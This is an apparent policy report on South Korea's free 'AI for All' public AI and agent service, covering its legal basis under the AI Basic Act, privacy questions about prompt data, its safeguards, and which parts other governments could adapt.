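The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, is drafting a guide on what companies should tell users of agents. Its eight items include what the agent may do, when it needs approval, what it has done, how to stop it and how to seek redress. In the example, the record of what the agent has done would matter most. But a guide does not create a right to compensation, and Cho Seong-eun, who presented the draft in November, said it would not be ready to publish this year.

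### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, would not get the woman her money back either, because it sets duties for companies and leaves compensation to other laws. Its strictest rules cover ten "high-impact" fields: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear operations, biometric data in criminal investigations, hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren.

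A company that uses AI in one of these fields must manage its risks, protect users, have people supervise the system, and explain its results as far as technically possible. It should also try to assess the system's effect on people's basic rights. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a 2026 paper by Seungmin Helen Lee for the Stimson Center in Washington, describes a draft decree that also requires the company to publish its risk plan, its measures to protect users and the contact details of the person in charge.

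The Act's duties have applied since 22 January 2026, but the government is not imposing fines for at least the first year. AI for All will therefore open when nobody can be fined for ignoring them. Even after that, the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a very small sum for a telecoms company. The maximum under the European Union's law is €35 million.

It is also unclear whether AI for All counts as high-impact. A general chatbot probably does not. The public-service category covers decisions by public bodies, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. An agent that checks a person's eligibility and files the form comes very close, but the office still makes the decision. Seungmin Helen Lee noted that the definition remained vague and that the science ministry has to judge each system by how widely people use it and how badly it could affect their rights. A service for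 51 million people should rate highly on how widely it is used.

The Act has separate safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but the operators' models may well fall below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. SK Telecom's 688-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and many more if it uses only some of its parameters at a time.

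Korean civil society groups have criticised the Act for reasons that bear on AI for All. In *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview published by Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, Chang Yeo-kyeong of the Institute for Digital Rights said that the science ministry had shut civil society out of the drafting and had not consulted the National Human Rights Commission. She objected that the ministry and its agencies review assessments of AI's effect on basic rights internally, without transparency. She argued that AI policy should be social policy and not just industrial policy.

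Chang's objection closely fits AI for All, although she was not talking about it and no Korean or foreign civil society group appears to have published a detailed criticism of its safeguards. The science ministry chose the operators, will probably judge them by their user numbers, and decides whether their agents are high-impact. The AI Safety Institute's role also comes under the minister's powers in the Act. A finding that an agent was unsafe would embarrass the ministry that had promoted it, which is a good reason to let an outside body test the agents and publish the results.

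### Who may use the prompts

TechRadar reports that the science ministry expects the operators to develop sources of income, such as using prompt data (what people type into the service). Someone applying for a benefit may have to describe an illness, a debt or a divorce. John Park, the AI developer who also criticised spending on an unlimited chatbot, argued that operators should keep information given for public services separate from advertising, commercial profiling and model training. People should be able to get essential services without agreeing to any other use of their data.

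Companies that run commercial chatbots already use some of this material. OpenAI may use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns the setting off, and Google may use some Gemini conversations (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026, *"업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지"*). An operator that did the same with conversations about recipes and holiday plans would be no worse than these companies. The case for stricter rules rests on the public-service agent, because people can give up a chatbot more easily than a benefit.

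Operators are allowed to use data without consent once they remove identifying details, but taking the name off a benefit application may not hide who wrote it, especially in a small town. Applications also contain information about other people, such as a husband's wages or a child's disability, and those people may never have used the service or seen its settings.

Current law offers some protection. Choi reported an analysis by Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, of companies that pass customer records to an outside AI provider. According to Cho, a provider that trains its own model on those records goes beyond the task it was given and needs the customers' consent or another legal basis. By the same reasoning, an operator that received records from a benefits office to process a claim could not simply add them to its training data. The protection is less clear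 when a person types the same facts into the operator's app, because the operator's terms and consent form then matter more.

From 9 March 2027, an amendment to the privacy law will give companies another legal route, letting them develop AI with personal data they have not anonymised, subject to conditions and review by the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. Park Jin-young (2026), in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*, reported that the draft rules of 23 November require a company to name a responsible person and destroy the data once it no longer needs them. Park added a day later that, for technology with a high risk to privacy, the company must also assess the danger in advance and strictly control access. The exception could let operators use material that now requires consent or anonymisation, though it is not known whether any of them will apply.

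The government is also thinking of paying people for their data. On 1 December, when President Lee proposed his data dividend, the science minister suggested that users who shared data on their activity could earn reward points, according to Kim Dong-won. This would respect Park's principle as long as people who refused got the same service without the points. But the offer would most tempt people short of money, who are also the most likely to tell the agent about debts and benefits. Leaving public-service conversations out of any reward scheme would avoid this problem with little harm to the models, which can learn from everything else.

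### What the government and operators have put in place

The ministry has had a red team attacking the services to find their weaknesses before launch. It is also setting up a team to respond to comments from the public. Kim Dong-won reported that the ministry's first inspection of the trial services was closed to outsiders.

Choi and Yoon reported on 26 November, shortly before the launch, that NIPA was still discussing privacy and AI safeguards with the three operators. The same day, Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비* that the programme was expected to strengthen its protections as agents became more common. Neither report gave a rule for who would compensate a user.

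The privacy regulator has told providers of generative AI to state in their privacy policies whether they train models on what users type, and how users can refuse. It also planned to publish a guide to AI agents and personal data by the end of 2026. Kim Byung-pil urged the regulator to specify which tasks an agent may do without approval, and how long companies may keep records and an agent's memory of past conversations. He also urged it to specify how the developer, the service provider and the suppliers of outside tools should share responsibility. He described designs in which a separate system controls access to personal data, so that the model cannot grant itself permission. An operator could adopt such a design without waiting for the guide.

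Kakao, one of the operators, has drawn up ethical principles for agents that act on their own, Choi Hye-rim reported in October. Such principles may improve a service's design, but the company writes them and can change them, and a user whose claim is rejected cannot enforce them.

In November, Kim Myung-joo, the head of the AI Safety Institute, told Kim Dong-won that a state that wants an AI society must give people somewhere to take the new problems that come with it. The ministry's response team could be that place if it can obtain an agent's records, get a wrong claim corrected and make the operator pay. If it only collects opinions, the woman in the example will still have to deal with the benefits office on her own.

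## What another government could copy

A government could copy one part of AI for All without adopting the rest. The programme combines six measures: a guarantee of free basic access, an agent for public services, the domestic-model quota, a grant of computing power, competition between several operators, and access by phone call and text message. South Korea can attempt all six together because it has its own models, an advanced digital government and a messaging app that almost everyone uses, a combination few other countries have.

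| Part | What it needs | What a country without that could do |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of free basic access | Money every year, or companies willing to share the cost | Set a fixed allowance, or cover only people who lack AI |
| Public-service agent | Connected government records and digital identity | Answer questions from official guidance and help people fill in forms |
| Domestic-model quota | Several good local models | Give local developers extra points in bidding |
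| Grant of computing power | Chips and data centres | Pay for computing rented from a cloud company |
| Several operators | A large market and companies able to serve it | Hire one operator on a short contract |
| Phone and text access | Speech recognition in local languages | Start with text messages |

### What each part takes

A government that guarantees free access has to decide who pays as use grows. South Korea split the cost with companies, which must match the state's GPU support with their own money. Bahk reported that they must also keep essential functions free even after the state-funded computing runs out. Companies accept such terms only if they expect to earn enough from paid features, and Naver did not take part. Elsewhere the state might have to pay the full cost, and a fixed allowance would make that cost easier to predict. An allowance would also fit the reasoning of Kim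 Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, who wrote of guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of computing.

The public-service agent depends most on the systems a government already has. To claim a childcare grant, for example, an agent has to confirm who the parent is, find the child in the population register and the family's income in the tax records, apply the rules, and send the claim to the right office in a format its computers accept. A better model will not help if the tax office cannot share records with the benefits office.

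South Korea has worked on this for three decades, moving from basic national information systems through broadband and online government to open data and AI, according to a lecture by Jong-sung Hwang published by the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ranked South Korea first of 33 members for government readiness to use AI, followed by France, Estonia, the United Kingdom and Denmark. South Korea scored 0.89 out of 1, against an average of 0.53, according to the OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*. The ranking uses 2023 data and covers strategies, oversight and existing uses of AI, so a high score does not prove that two particular offices can exchange records. The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* also advised South Korea to simplify coordination among bodies with overlapping duties, so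 that they do not work in isolation.

A country without connected records could stop at an earlier stage, with a chatbot that explains the childcare grant, asks the parent for the family's details and fills in the form for her to check and send. That would save her much of the trouble, but it would not help parents who had never heard of the grant, whom the Korean agent is supposed to find.

Without several good local models, operators will have to give people worse answers to meet the quota. Another government could drop the quota and favor local industry when scoring bids, as South Korea also does. Jang reported that bidders could earn 50 points for convenience and their plans to win and keep users, 30 for quality and stability, and 20 for their contribution to the Korean AI industry. The government could also copy South Korea's subsidy rule, under which, Jang wrote, state support does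 not cover the use of foreign models. Operators could then use a foreign model for a hard question, but at their own expense. Local developers would have a price advantage but no guaranteed share of the work.

A government can support computing without offering the public a chatbot, as India does. Through the IndiaAI Mission, its government has secured more than 18,000 AI processors and supplies computing to start-ups and research bodies at up to 40% below the usual cost, according to Jang. Those users do not have to provide a free public service in return, whereas South Korea's operators do. A government with no chips of its own could attach South Korea's condition to rented computing.

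Competition is harder to arrange in a small market, where three companies would each have to build a service and connect it to government systems. The state could build those connections once and let any approved company use them. Then even a single operator would know the government could replace it.

Access by phone and text is the easiest part to copy, because it works on phones people already own and requires no new app. Copying Kakao's approach is harder. In many countries the most popular messaging app is WhatsApp, which belongs to the American company Meta, so the government would need a foreign company's agreement to reach its citizens that way. A government could also use local portals, banking apps and shopping sites. An industry source told Jang that adding Korean models to portals and apps people already used might be cheaper and more effective than building a new service.

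### TechRadar's advice

The most direct advice to other governments came from Schwartz, who wrote in a TechRadar opinion article that they should "copy the principle before they copy the product". He meant the principle that nobody should lose access to basic AI because of its price. He expected AI to become so important that relying entirely on monthly subscriptions would create a new digital divide.

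Schwartz did not think this required a state-backed rival to ChatGPT. Models improve so quickly that a government would have to keep paying to stay close to the leading companies, which already compete to offer the public better general chatbots. Those companies have much less reason to explain a country's parental benefits, find the right form and help someone complete it, so Schwartz thought public money should go to that work. He wanted governments to guarantee a useful minimum tied to public services and leave companies to sell more powerful models and creative tools.

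John Park, the developer at AGI, Inc., gave Schwartz a practical version of this argument. He would add AI to services people already use, such as government call centres, tax assistance, benefit applications and appointment booking. The budgets for those services would then cover the AI, as they cover websites now. A tax office could also judge the result by its own measures, such as how many returns contained mistakes and how long people waited for help.

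Park expected the United States to develop a more fragmented system, with separate programmes for tax, benefits, healthcare, education and libraries. Basic functions such as search, translation, summaries and form filling could become free or almost free. The government would mainly ensure that people could reach the services, that their data stayed private, and that they could ask a human to review a decision. Schwartz found this more convincing than the Korean plan, which he called a "very expensive live experiment rather than a blueprint".

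Separate programmes would make mistakes easier to contain. If the tax assistant failed, the health service could keep using its own, and each office could launch its assistant when it was ready. But people's problems often involve several offices. A man who loses his job may need unemployment pay, cheaper health insurance and a change to his tax payments. Under Park's system, he would have to know about all three and find the assistant for each. With a shared agent, he could explain once what had happened and get directions to all three. Governments could get much of this benefit by giving the separate assistants one shared starting point, without paying for a general chatbot.

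### The case for a general chatbot

Most people deal with the benefits office only a few times a year, if that, and many would never install a government app for it. But they might open a general assistant every day to translate a message or plan a meal, and once they are used to it, it could also tell them about a grant. GOV.UK Chat, by comparison, reaches only people who have already installed the government's app.

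A general assistant also gives local models far more use than a benefits service would. Lee Seung-hyun, who used to work on the government's digital platform and is now at the Korean AI company Liner, told Jang that Korean developers had less experience than global companies in running large services. He thought AI for All could give them that experience, while foreign models made up for early weaknesses in quality. A benefits assistant would give developers experience with a much narrower range of questions.

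These are good reasons to consider a general chatbot, but the first reason assumes that people will use the new chatbot. Wu Cheng-yueh (2026), in *南韓推全民免費公共AI*, reported President Lee's warning that people would not keep using the service unless it was clearly better than private products. Someone who avoids chatbots may avoid a Korean one too. In Kakao's case, the familiar app may attract more people than the general chatbot. A government could put a public-service agent in a popular app and leave out general features such as meal planning.

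A government could also let commercial chatbots use its agent. A person could ask ChatGPT about a grant, and ChatGPT would pass the question to the government's system. In South Korea, this would reach about 23 million people without persuading them to switch. But it would also send sensitive questions through an American company, which Lee wants to avoid. On 1 December he told his cabinet that "our data should be managed by us" and cited a breach involving Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

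The argument about demand for local models applies only to countries that have such models or could realistically develop them. Elsewhere, almost the only argument for a state-backed general chatbot is that it gives people access to AI, and the government could probably provide that more cheaply by buying an existing service.

### A small state with no models of its own

A country of half a million people can buy access from a foreign company, as Malta did. It gets a good chatbot quickly without hiring engineers to build one. The Korean plan's access guarantee and public-service agent also suit a country of this size. A small government may find the agent easier to build because it has fewer offices to connect. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, came third in the OECD ranking.

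A state that uses a foreign supplier's model gives up control over it. The supplier can raise the price when the contract ends, and the supplier's own government can order it to withdraw the product. The state can limit the damage by keeping its records and the agent's connections on its own systems, so that it can change the chatbot without rebuilding everything else. It should also agree on renewal terms before its citizens depend on the service.

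Instead of buying, the country could run a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Hong Kong's HKChat is based on models from one such developer, DeepSeek. If one in five of the country's half-million people used such a service each day, it would need about 20 B200 chips, based on the ratio of 5,000 daily users per chip that a South Korean official gave in September. Leasing them at the Korean price would cost about $1.2 million a year. Finding people to run the service safely might be harder than funding it.

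In poorer countries, a free AI subscription is of little use to people without a reliable connection. Jeong Gon Kim's *Bridging Gaps in Global AI Adoption* (2026) compared countries using an International Monetary Fund index of readiness for AI. It concluded that better digital infrastructure was the urgent priority for low-income and lower-middle-income countries, alongside education and skills. Text messages may be the only part of the Korean plan that these countries could offer most people soon.

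### A middle-sized state with strong telecoms but weak models

A country of 20 million people with good mobile coverage and three large phone companies could copy much of how South Korea delivers the service, even if it has no model that can compete with the leading ones. Its phone companies would already have customers, billing systems and call centres, and they could compete to offer access by app, phone and text. The state could give them computing power in return for a free basic service.

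The quota would do harm in a country with weak local models. If those models could answer only 30% of questions as well as foreign ones, a rule sending them 80% of questions would give people worse answers to at least half of what they asked. The government could instead require operators to run their models inside the country and show that they could switch to another. Local companies could adapt a downloaded model to the national language and laws, which would give them useful work without the cost of training their own large model.

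A downloaded model also offers some protection if a foreign government tries to cut off access. Washington can order a company to stop serving customers abroad, but it cannot easily switch off a copy already running on computers there. The country would still depend on foreign developers for newer versions, and its service would fall behind if they stopped publishing them. The country would also give up most of the industrial benefit South Korea hopes for, at least at first. If two or more local models became good enough, the government could introduce a small quota for them and raise it as they improved.

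### A large economy with its own model makers

A large economy could adopt all six parts, but it has other ways to create demand for its models. Japan is starting with its own officials. *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (Digital Agency, 2026) describes a trial of the agency's AI platform, Gennai, with about 180,000 government staff from May 2026. The agency selects Japanese language models for the platform to make the country less dependent on others. Staff can also turn their knowledge of a task into instructions for AI agents and share these with colleagues.

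Japan's approach gives Japanese developers 180,000 officials as steady users without an advertising campaign. An official who knows the tax rules is also more likely than a member of the public to notice a wrong answer about tax. But South Korea's operators hope for 15 million users, and officials' work differs from what most people want from a chatbot. Japan's approach also doesn't directly help people who lack AI at home.

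The United States has even less use for the quota. Americans already rely mainly on American models, so requiring 80% domestic use would change little. Special support for three companies could also disadvantage their rivals in an already competitive market. The agent would be more useful, but it would be hard to build as a single national service because states run many of the benefits people apply for. Park's separate programmes fit this division of powers, and the federal government would not have to connect everything, but the public would have to deal with the gaps between programmes.

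### What other governments have said

No government appears to have cited AI for All as a model. There is no known statement to that effect by a minister, parliament or official body in Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India or the United States, though a passing remark in a committee hearing would be easy to miss.

Taiwan's press has followed the plan, but Wu's report of 2 December quoted no Taiwanese official. It relied on foreign reports and cited a Korea University researcher who thought a public service had natural advantages in security, trust and links to government. It also described the service as free for life, which is more than the ministry promised.

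Several governments have policies that resemble one part of the Korean plan, but most began earlier, and none is evidence that anyone copied South Korea. Japan's large trial and GOV.UK Chat both started in May, two months before South Korea called for bids. Two days after the call, Jang was already comparing the plan with India's computing scheme and Pair, an AI tool for Singapore's civil servants. Singapore's free subscriptions go back to its 2026 budget.

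The American government's known objections are to earlier Korean technology policies, but they still matter to any government thinking of copying the quota. A country that exports a lot to the United States might prefer to give local developers extra points, which is less conspicuous than a fixed limit on foreign models, although the American government could object to the extra points too.

The service has no public results yet, so a cautious official would have little to cite except the bidding terms. Other governments' silence after five months does not mean that they have rejected the idea.

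### How South Korea promotes the plan abroad

Even before AI for All existed, South Korea wanted to influence other countries' AI policies. In September 2025, the National AI Strategy Committee made contributing to a "global AI basic society" one of three pillars of national policy, according to its AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Lee uses "AI basic society" to mean one in which everyone shares in the benefits of AI.

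President Lee Jae-myung presented the idea on 24 July 2026 in his San Francisco AI Declaration, to an audience that included Korean business leaders and the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chae Seok-won (2026) reported in *이재명 대통령 '샌프란시스코 AI 선언' 발표* that Lee promised 50 million people would take part in AI for All from the end of the year. Lee said that using AI across public services would create the world's most dynamic AI market, and that the demand would help the global industry grow. He then asked the companies to invest in South Korea.

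Officials had presented the programme at home as a way to depend less on foreign AI, but in San Francisco Lee offered it to foreign AI companies as a business opportunity. The two aims can be compatible, since Nvidia supplies the chips and foreign companies can invest in other parts of the Korean market. But OpenAI and Anthropic can get at most a fifth of the model use in AI for All itself.

Haggard wrote that Lee set the plans in motion at the summit, but the ministry had called for bids 11 days earlier, so the summit gave an existing programme a larger audience. In his closing remarks, Lee said that South Korea had spent years catching up with advanced countries and now wanted to move a step ahead and become a model for everyone (Song Dae-seong, 2026, *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령*). He also promised to help spread the philosophy of the AI basic society internationally (Park Ji-won, 2026, *李 '샌프란시스코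 AI 선언' 통해*).

The declaration offered other countries more than a free chatbot. Lee said the government was working with international organisations on a Global AI Hub, and he wanted countries and companies to cooperate on AI suited to each nation's language, culture and industries. He described help for developing countries as an investment that would produce new talent, services and markets. A government that accepted the offer might get training, computing power or help with a language model without ever adopting AI for All.

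South Korea will have another opportunity when it holds the G20 presidency in 2028. The presiding country hosts the meetings and has a large say in the agenda. Lee had already argued, as Haggard noted, that AI must give every nation a fair opportunity. If the operators keep to the ministry's schedule, they should have completed their services by 2028, and South Korea could show other governments how people had used them.

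Lee's argument that a country should manage its own data may limit what South Korea can sell to other governments, because those that agree will hesitate to send their citizens' benefit claims through a Korean service. They may be more interested in the designs. Japan's Digital Agency is making part of Gennai open source so that local governments and companies can reuse it. South Korea could do the same with the software that connects AI for All's agents to public records. Another government could then adapt that software to its own offices and run it with whatever model it chose.
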